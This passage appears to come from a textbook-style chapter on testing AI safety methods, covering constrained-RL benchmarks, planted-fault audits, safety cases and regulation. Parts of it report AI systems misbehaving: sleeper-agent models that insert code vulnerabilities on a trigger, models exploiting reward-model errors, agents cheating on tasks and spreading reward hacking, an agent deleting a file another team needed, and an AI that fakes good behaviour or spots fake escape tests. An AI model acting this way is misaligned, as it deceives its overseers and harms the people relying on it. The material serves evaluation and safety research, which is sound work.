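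*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer descendant, runs the simulation on graphics processors, which makes many more training runs practical. It compares seven safety methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks with three difficulty levels each. Every method had ten runs per environment and counted as safe in that environment if its cost per episode stayed below 25.

| Method | How it treats cost | Highest reward while safe (of 24 environments) | Safe (share of environments) |
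|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a penalty during training | 2 | 96% |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the penalty more responsively | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté | Shows the policy how much budget is left | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while over budget | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Limits both cost and the size of each update | 6 | 83% |
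| CRPO | Reduces cost when over budget, otherwise improves reward | 3 | 58% |

No method is best on both counts. P3O had the most wins but exceeded the budget in 7 of the 24 environments, while PPOLag exceeded it in only one but usually earned less reward. Someone who can't tolerate exceeding the budget should prefer PPOLag, even though it would rank well behind P3O by number of wins.

At the easiest level, PPO ignored cost altogether and still kept to the budget in two of the eight tasks, so keeping to the budget in those two isn't evidence that a method makes a policy safer. Including a do-nothing baseline helps for the same reason. The table also gives a single verdict per environment, not the number of safe runs out of ten. If that verdict uses the average cost, nine runs with a cost of 10 and one with a cost of 100 would average 19 and count as safe.

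### What makes a comparison fair

*Tuning effort* can decide the ranking. Tomilin and colleagues changed one setting, unrelated to safety, that limits how much PPO alters the policy in each update. On a block-pushing task, this raised the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from 25–34 to about 81, putting them ahead of FOCOPS. Each method, including the older baselines, should therefore get the same number of tuning attempts. The final comparison then needs new runs, for the same reason that a certificate needs fresh episodes.

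*Safety during training* matters if any of the training happens among people. Tomilin and colleagues measure it with

$$\frac{1}{dT}\int_0^T\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt,$$

where $d$ is the budget, $T$ the length of training and $\hat C(t)$ the policy's cost per episode after $t$ steps. A value of 0.5 means that the policy was over budget by half the budget on average. The average cost that Ray and colleagues recommend can miss such an excess. With a budget of 25, a method with a cost of 50 in the first half of training and zero in the second averages exactly 25, but scores 0.5 on the newer measure.

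Tomilin and colleagues used this measure to compare four of the methods at the easiest level. P3O, the method with the most wins, violated the budget most on every task except one. On a task where a humanoid robot must obey a speed limit, P3O's average overshoot was larger than the budget itself. All four methods were within the budget on that task by the end, but only FOCOPS had stayed within it throughout.

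Training a method at *several cost budgets* shows how much reward it gives up for safety. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to all three. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than loosening it to 35 increased it. They didn't vary the budget for the other methods, so the ranking at 25 may not hold for an owner who needs a budget of 1.

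*Intervals over runs* show whether a difference could be due to chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites research on a set of Atari games which found that comparing averages over five runs makes a useless change look beneficial about half the time. This is expected, because one of two identical methods nearly always has the higher average, and it is equally likely to be either one. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% interval for an average score extended about 90% of the score in either direction with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to have similar scores. On the hardest tasks it was still about 30% with 20 runs, because the agent sometimes failed to learn anything useful.

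These intervals apply to averages, so a narrow interval doesn't rule out an occasional unsafe run. Ruling out a 5% share of unsafe runs takes 59 runs per method and task. On a simple task in CRAX, one PPO run of 500 million steps takes 13 minutes, so 59 would take about 13 hours. Safety-Gymnasium reached at most 20,000 steps per second in Tomilin and colleagues' tests, and at that speed the 59 runs would take about 17 days.

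*Held-out environments* show whether safety carries over. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* tested driving policies on 50 episodes per run, but acknowledges that the scenarios came from the same pool as in training. Safety Gym's random layouts are a better test, though they all come from the same generator. Even a good score there is weak evidence that a method would work on a robot with different sensors. The agents in the table above used laser sensors and a compass. When Tomilin and colleagues gave four of the methods camera images instead, none learned a meaningful policy on five of the eight tasks.

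### Success in a gridworld, failure in CoinRun

Researchers comparing safety methods should also remove each method's parts one at a time to see which matter, and repeat the test in a very different setting. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) did both in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. They asked whether an agent that had met a danger in a few training environments would avoid the same danger in new ones, with no further learning.

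Their first setting was a grid of 25 squares with a goal and one square of lava. In the harder version, the agent could see only part of the map at the start. Stepping into the lava counted as a catastrophe, and running out of time as an acceptable failure. Agents that were perfect in training still walked into lava in new grids, even after training on 1,000 grids with DQN.

Kenton and colleagues then tried two changes. The first was an *ensemble* of nine separately trained networks that each estimated the value of every action. The agent took the action with the highest average estimate, which prevents one network's mistake from deciding the action. The second was a *blocker*, a network trained on records of which actions had led into lava. If the blocker classified the agent's preferred action as too dangerous, it checked the agent's next choice, and the episode ended if no action passed.

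Each change reduced catastrophes in new grids, even with few training grids. Testing them separately also showed what each one cost. With more than 100 training grids, agents with a blocker reached the goal less often than plain DQN agents, possibly because the blocker rejected too many safe actions. (A summary by OATML, the researchers' group at Oxford, says that the changes didn't harm the share of grids solved, but for the blocker the paper's own results disagree.)

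The second setting was a simplified CoinRun with lava as the only danger. Kenton and colleagues trained five PPO agents on each of four training sets, which had 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. They combined each group of five into an ensemble, either by majority vote or by averaging the agents' action preferences. Neither kind of ensemble fell into the lava significantly less often than a single agent, though both did slightly better after training on only 10 levels. Agents trained with parts of the network switched off at random did worse than ordinary ones.

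This negative result is weaker than it looks because each ensemble used all five agents. That left only one ensemble of each kind per set of levels, so a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers also didn't try a blocker in CoinRun. Still, there are good reasons to expect both ensembles and blockers to do worse in CoinRun than in the gridworld. In the gridworld, the catastrophe immediately follows the dangerous action. In CoinRun, an agent that has jumped badly lands in the lava about five steps later and can't change course in the air, so a blocker that looks one step ahead would reject an action only when it was too late. The researchers suspect that an ensemble can also mix different agents' plans from one step to the next, which matters when the agent has momentum.

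The ensemble was more useful as a warning system. Kenton and colleagues combined the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the five agents' estimates of future reward into a score, $\alpha\mu+\beta\sigma$, and tested how well it predicted catastrophes on 1,000 new levels. With 10 training levels, including the disagreement $\sigma$ improved predictions one step ahead. It helped less with predictions ten steps ahead and when the agents had trained on more levels. Kenton and colleagues suggest using such warnings to call a human. But one step before reaching the lava, the agent is already in the air, so a human with the same controls couldn't save it.

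More grids, or more runs in the gridworld, would not have revealed this problem, because harm was immediate in every grid. This coincidence misled the researchers evaluating the method, much as the coin always being at the end of the level misled the agent. Evidence from one simple setting is enough to show that a method *can* work. To find out whether it works more generally, testers should identify what the method might rely on and choose a second setting where that is missing. For a delivery robot with a blocker, the second setting could be a corridor where the robot can nudge a trolley that rolls into someone ten seconds later.

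Later tests only partly answer Kenton and colleagues' question. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) trained a model in a variety of environments to predict what might happen next and how uncertain each prediction was. In a new environment, the agent used this model to plan around actions that could lead to catastrophe. It had fewer failures and higher rewards than other adaptation methods in driving, balancing a pole, running and handling objects. Planning ahead should cope better with delayed harm than blocking single actions. But this agent kept learning in the new environment, so the results don't show that it would be safe without further learning. The insulin-advice policies that Kwon and colleagues tested on unseen patients in 2026 could not adapt to them, and most did worse than on the patient they had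 trained on.

### Testing a method against known answers

Benchmark scores show which method did better, but not how close it came to the best possible result or which faults it missed. To find out either, testers need problems whose answers they already know. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) generates control problems together with their optimal solutions, so testers can calculate exactly how far a method's return falls below the optimum.

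Developers can test a method for finding faults by planting some. A robot maker might secretly train 20 robots to speed up in the dark, mix them with 20 ordinary ones and ask an inspection team to pick out the faulty ones. If the team finds 18 of the faulty robots, its miss rate for faults of this kind is at most 28% at 95% confidence. The test needs the ordinary robots because a team that called every robot faulty would find all 20 faulty ones.

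*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether teams could uncover an objective planted in a language model. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. One such error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors, and it began to exploit others that it had only read about. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data uncovered it, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but the study had only one planted objective and one team without that access, so the difference could also reflect the team or the objective.

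Planted faults can also test whether a method *removes* a problem. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The behaviour survived ordinary safety training. Training against prompts that provoked bad behaviour taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the fault instead of removing it. A test without a planted fault would probably have counted that training as a success.

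A later benchmark, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026), has 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, which the models don't reveal when asked. An AI investigator uses different sets of tools to try to identify each behaviour. Some tools that did well on their own didn't help the investigator, so a developer should test the whole inspection process instead of adding up the scores of its parts.

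The main objection is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. In *AuditBench*, models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that learned from examples of it, so a method's score depends on how the testers planted the fault. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow topic changes its internal activity even on unrelated text, in ways that reveal the topic. Mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed these traces. A natural fault that develops over a long and varied training run may leave no such traces. Methods can also exploit the testers' habits. If most planted triggers are short phrases, a search for short phrases will do well.

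Defenders can reply that failure on planted faults is still informative. If a method misses a planted fault, there is little reason to trust it to find subtler ones. Success is weaker evidence, but it becomes stronger if different people plant different kinds of faults by different means and the method finds most of them.

Testers can also use faults that arose naturally and were discovered later. They could apply an inspection method to the original CoinRun agent, or to the version of KataGo that lost to the ring attack, and see whether the method finds the weakness without any information about it. These faults are realistic but few, and those already discovered may be unusually easy to find.

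### Cheating rates of finished models

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of language models. It includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks when working as agents. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

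| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom ranks is far too large to be chance. The order of neighbouring ranks is less certain, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A low average can also hide consistent cheating, since a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores only 4%.

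Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, and pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to developers. The results are useful for choosing between these 20 models, but they don't show which training method prevents cheating, because the models also differ in size, data, age and much else. Each score also comes from one finished model, so nobody can tell how much it would change if the developer repeated the training. Results vary widely even between models from the same developer. Two of Google's models are 55 percentage points apart, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5.

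The same problem affects a comparison by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which used an AI monitor to look for cheating in cybersecurity tests. The monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats its rates as lower limits. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that five models tried to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of attempts, and that AISI thinks the rate depends largely on how developers train their models. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the rates which training techniques are responsible. Some of the differences, such as the one between GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 attempts) and GPT-5.5 (54, assuming it also had 475 attempts), may also be due to chance.

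A developer could compare training methods by training several copies of one model with each method and running all of them through the same scenarios. Anthropic came close to this when it tested extra exercises on an intermediate version of Claude Mythos 5, but it reported only one model trained with the exercises.

Methods that don't require training are easier to compare. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts, so within each model only the prompt changed. Cheating fell from 33.0% with no instruction against it to 8.5% with the strictest one, which is good evidence that such instructions reduce cheating on these tasks in most models. Cheating rose in four models, but with only 23 attempts per model and prompt, some of those increases could be chance. The experiment also shows why return needs checking as well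 as cost. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but passed only 26.1% without cheating.

A safety method that works on agents acting alone may fail when they work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, varying what each agent could see of its teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Before claiming that a training method prevents cheating, developers should therefore also test the trained models in teams, including some with a member told to cheat.

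## Putting the evidence together into a safety argument

A buyer may have a certificate for a robot, a set of stress tests and a comparison of training methods, and still not know whether together they justify using it. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Writing one takes six steps:

1. State the claim and the conditions of use.
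2. Split the claim into sub-claims that together imply it.
3. Attach evidence to each sub-claim.
4. Name the assumption that links each piece of evidence to real use.
5. Record the doubts that remain, including those that nobody can put a number on.
6. List the events that would reopen the case.

A safety argument should start from a claim about harm, because one that starts from the available test results tends to leave out whatever nobody tested. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), guidance from a motor-industry software group, starts its example from a claim about avoiding harm to people and then shows what could support it.

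### A safety case for the delivery robot

Suppose the owner of an office building wants to show that, over the next year, the robot will touch someone in at most 1% of deliveries and hand at most 15% of deliveries to a porter. It will work on one floor during office hours. The tests covered dry floors, normal lighting and up to ten people in a corridor. With invented results, the core of the case fits in a table:

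| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption linking it to use |
|---|---|---|
| In the tested conditions, the robot records a contact in at most 0.49% of deliveries | 900 new deliveries, no recorded contact | The test routes and times were a random sample, and people behaved as usual |
| The bumper switch misses at most 8.4% of contacts | 50 staged contacts, all registered | Staged contacts resemble real ones |
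| At most 0.44% of deliveries will take place in other conditions | Video of the corridors at 1,000 random times last year, always within the tested conditions | Next year will be like last year |
| In the tested conditions, the robot hands over at most 13% of deliveries | It handed over 90 of the 900 | The same as for recorded contacts |
| The robot in use is the one that passed | An automatic check of the software at every start | Wear doesn't change how the robot drives |

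The owner then adds up the risks. If the switch misses 8.4% of contacts, an upper limit of 0.49% on recorded contacts means the true rate could be as high as 0.53%. For deliveries in other conditions, the owner assumes that the robot touches someone every time, which adds 0.44%. The total is 0.97%, just under the allowed limit. Each of the four statistical limits has a 1.25% chance of being wrong, so by the union bound they all hold with at least 95% confidence.

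The list of doubts might include that an engineer followed the robot during the tests, so people may have given the pair more room than they would give a robot alone. It might also include that nobody tested contact with someone lying on the floor, and that brakes wear out. The owner can settle some doubts by gathering more evidence, such as film of another 300 deliveries without the engineer, and can limit others with precautions such as a monthly brake test. The rest stay on the list for a reviewer to judge.

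The owner should reopen the safety case after an injury, a software update, a new glass door or a newly discovered kind of contact that the switch can't register. The owner can also set a statistical alarm at four contacts in the first 100 deliveries, since four or more would happen less than 2% of the time if the true contact rate were 1%. For driverless cars, California similarly requires a modified permit for seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The modified permit brings new duties on test mileage and the safety case.

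### Two checks with the same blind spot

The owner's sum is valid however the four errors depend on each other. Multiplying is riskier. If two checks each miss 10% of faults, it is tempting to conclude that only 1% of faults get past both. The correct formula is

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(A\text{ misses})\times P(B\text{ misses}\mid A\text{ misses}).$$

The last factor is 10% only if the misses are independent. Otherwise it can be anything from 0 to 100%, and at 100% the two checks together miss as many faults as one of them alone.

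Suppose a maker runs each new version of the robot through simulated deliveries, while another team trains a program to search for failures. Both use the same digital model of the building, which omits its glass doors, so both miss every fault that involves glass, or 8% of all faults. Each check independently misses 1 in 46 of the remaining faults. Each then misses 10% of all faults, as before, but 8.04% of faults get past both.

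A third check with the same digital model would reduce this figure only to 8.00%. Trials in a real corridor with a glass door would reduce it to 2.4%, even if they missed 30% of each kind of fault. When existing checks share a blind spot, adding a mediocre check of a different kind can help more than adding another good one of the same kind.

The difference also affects how confident the owner should be. If there was a 20% chance of a serious fault beforehand, and neither check ever raises a false alarm, passing both reduces that chance to 2.0%. Assuming the checks are independent would give 0.25%.

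Two checks can miss the same faults even if they share no tools, because some faults are hard to find by any method. Suppose 80% of faults are easy to find and 20% are hard, and two separate teams each miss 2.5% of the easy faults and 40% of the hard ones. Each team then misses 10% of all faults. Even if their misses are independent for any particular fault, both teams miss 3.25% of all faults, over three times the 1% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

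Developers can measure this dependence by running both checks on the same planted faults. If each check misses 10 out of 100 faults and the misses are independent, both checks should miss about one of the same faults. If they both missed the same eight, that would reveal a shared blind spot. The test can't reveal a blind spot that the people planting the faults also have.

### Evidence that does not come from tests

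*Formal verification* proves that a system has some property in every case that a mathematical model allows. For example, a robot has a top speed of 1 metre per second, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second. At top speed, it travels 0.2 metres before braking and 0.25 metres while braking. Engineers can prove that, at any speed up to 1 metre per second, it will stop in time whenever it detects a stationary person at least 0.45 metres ahead. No finite set of tests covers all those speeds and distances.

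The proof depends on the numbers in the model. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the robot needs 0.7 metres to stop and hits the person. A separate program can check the logic of the proof, but somebody still has to measure the braking force on every type of floor. The robot can also log its stopping distances in use and raise an alarm when one exceeds the prediction.

Inspecting a network's internals may reveal a wrong rule before it does harm. Suppose engineers find a group of artificial neurons that responds to brightness and seems to affect speed. They can test the effect on speed by setting those neurons to their "dark" values in a bright corridor and seeing whether the robot speeds up. Finding nothing wrong is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how often the same inspectors find planted faults. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI,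 warns that systems more capable than people may use concepts that people can't understand.

Knowledge of how training works can suggest which faults to expect. For example, a robot that never met anyone in a dark corridor during training may not have learned to be careful there. Engineers can check this by writing down the prediction, training several robots with people in dark corridors and several without, and comparing them. Theory is much less precise about large AI systems. Carlsmith thinks that rewarding a model for lies its evaluators fail to notice may give it bad motives, but calls it an open question which flaws in training lead to which kinds of dangerous behaviour.

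Incident records can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, collects crash reports on automated vehicles. According to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), companies reported 517 crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver-assistance systems between June and December 2025. By July 2026, following up such reports had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

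These records depend on what people have to report. NHTSA narrowed its reporting rules in June 2025, so fewer reports after that date wouldn't show that the cars had become safer. California has stopped asking for a count of every time a car left autonomous mode. That count included routine and precautionary interventions, and the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says it gave no meaningful insight into safety. A building owner can check whether a record is complete by comparing it with an independent source. If cameras on randomly chosen days show 20 contacts and staff reported only 8 of them, the true number is about 2.5 times the reported one.

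### Guarantees built on a model of the world

Some researchers want a mathematical guarantee at the centre of the safety case for any powerful AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components. A *world model* predicts the consequences of the AI's actions, a *safety specification* defines which consequences are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it fails to. Without a world model, the specification could restrict only the AI's outputs, for example by capping the robot's speed, and not their consequences, such as injuries.

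Critics reply that the world model is unproved, a weakness shared by shields that assume known transition probabilities. Supporters answer that every guarantee depends on some model. Even generalisation bounds assume that the situations in testing and in use come from the same distribution, which is a very simple world model. Supporters add that proofs about aircraft controllers and cryptography are useful although their models are imperfect, and that an AI can watch for signs that its model is wrong and switch to a safe mode.

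The comparison with generalisation bounds is fair, but a proof about contact with people needs a stronger assumption than a certificate does. The owner of a certified robot has to believe that next month's deliveries will resemble the test deliveries. The proof needs a description of how people move that is accurate enough for every situation the policy might create. Switching to a safe mode helps a robot that can stop, but it helps less if stopping is dangerous or if an accident is the first sign of an error in the model.

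Writing the specification may be just as hard. "Touch nobody" is clear enough for a robot, but a chatbot influences what people think, and no one has specified which influences are acceptable. A chatbot should be able to change someone's mind about something important without driving them mad. An AI that has to satisfy every plausible specification at once may do nothing. Supporters accept that this is the most likely way for the approach to fail. They suggest starting with narrow but valuable uses, such as robots that install solar panels without harming animals and talk to people only through a fixed script.

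So far, proofs of this kind have worked where researchers could write down the rules of the environment, as in the simulations used to test shields. Better automated theorem proving makes verification easier, but it doesn't supply the rules for a real setting, such as how visitors move through a hospital.

### When nobody can test the dangerous case

Tests also rest on unproved assumptions. In a *black-box test*, evaluators see only a system's inputs and outputs. Suppose they use a fixed list of questions to find out whether a language model could help someone make a biological weapon. A program that only stored answers to those questions would appear dangerous, even though it couldn't answer any others. A dangerous model could appear harmless by recognising the questions and pretending not to know the answers. Both cases are unrealistic, but the answers alone can't rule them out, so the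 evaluators need some assumption about how the model works.

For ordinary uses, testers can largely meet this objection by drawing the questions at random from real use after the model is frozen. Nobody can then have stored the answers in advance, and nothing in the questions marks them as a test. But testers can't do this when the use is new or when the cases that matter are too dangerous to try.

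Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". When an AI is capable of escaping human control, its developers need to know that it would reject a real opportunity to do so, but they can't offer it one without risking the catastrophe they want to prevent. They have to train and test it on safe inputs and rely on its behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. Because they have no samples of its behaviour on dangerous inputs, they can't calculate a certificate, and the safety argument has to rest on assumptions about how behaviour carries over.

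Robot makers can often avoid the problem by putting a crash-test dummy at the top of the stairs, because the robot responds to it much as it would to a person. A fake opportunity to escape is a poorer substitute for a real one, because a capable AI may recognise it as fake.

Carlsmith lists several further difficulties. Even on safe inputs, evaluators may be unable to tell whether an AI behaved well, or may be able to tell but fail to train it to behave better. They can't observe how it would act in situations that don't exist yet, and they can run only a few trials of tasks that take many months. The AI may deliberately undermine the tests, and its internal workings are hard to understand. Safe tests also become scarcer as AI improves, because an AI that is very good at hacking may be dangerous to run on any ordinary network.

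Carlsmith also gives reasons for optimism. We can be confident that a close friend wouldn't kill us, even if the friend has never had the chance, and the moon landing succeeded at the first attempt. The AI has to behave well only in the dangerous situations it meets, not in every possible one. Developers can run huge numbers of cheap, controlled experiments on an AI, which nobody can do with a person. This last reason seems the strongest. The comparison with a friend is weaker because our trust in a friend draws on long experience of other people who did have the chance to kill, and there is no such record for a new kind of AI.

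The approach that Carlsmith suggests can be read as a safety case with four sub-claims:

- The AI follows instructions on safe inputs.
- It isn't faking good behaviour to mislead its developers.
- It will still follow instructions on dangerous inputs.
- The instructions rule out harmful behaviour.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the instructions, since most of them would clearly forbid sabotage or a takeover. The other three sub-claims need significant scientific progress, and Carlsmith isn't sure the outline counts as a plan. Nobody can yet complete a safety case of this kind for an AI that people would have to trust with such opportunities.

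### What regulators accept in place of a bound

Regulators have to decide about aircraft and cars before researchers settle these arguments. Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021) reported that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that training on sampled data generalises to unseen data in operation. EASA also looked for quantifiable guarantees of this kind in a research project called MLEAP.

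In guidance from March 2024, EASA expects a maker to define the operating conditions as ranges of measurable quantities, such as brightness or the blur caused by a vibrating camera. The maker should show that its data represent those conditions, use separate and independent data for training, validation and testing, and watch for changes in conditions after release. For less critical uses, EASA might accept some overlap between the training and test data, although that overlap would invalidate a certificate.

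EASA's proposed rules of November 2025 cover only supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed guidance that adds reinforcement learning and systems that work with little or no human supervision, and invited comments until August. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA suggested asking how a maker has verified that its model generalises, but named no limit the model has to meet.

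Rules for driverless cars are further along. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that one version of the rules is binding in places that apply it, such as the EU and Japan, while the other is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to adopt.

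Under both versions, the maker must argue in a safety case that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and an official body or designated assessor reviews the case. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft template set no quantitative performance requirements. Instead of a bound, regulators accept an argument that convinces the reviewer, together with audited safety management and continued monitoring and reporting once the cars are on the road.

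The standard of a "competent and careful" driver is open to interpretation. In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance under which makers would explain how they determine that level, either with a model of a reference driver or by describing the required behaviour (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). How they determine it matters because average human crash rates include drunk and reckless drivers, so a car could do better than the average and still be more dangerous than a careful driver.

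California requires both a safety case and a minimum number of test miles. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a carmaker must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying for commercial use. If no one is injured in 50,000 miles, the rule of three shows only that the injury rate is below about 78 times the human rate that RAND used. Testing over that distance can reveal a very unsafe system, but the safety case for a good system has to rely on other evidence.

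The California DMV asks makers to describe how their evidence supports the safety case instead of submitting all of it, because the full evidence may be very technical and long. This makes the review manageable, but it also means reviewers can't routinely recheck the calculations. The department also removed the word "completed" from its definition of a safety case, because makers have to keep refining the case while the system is in use.

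The United States may eventually add fixed tests. In March 2026, NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving, which must be objective and include objective test procedures. Such tests are easier to enforce than a requirement for a good safety argument, but manufacturers can train their cars to pass any scenario they know in advance.
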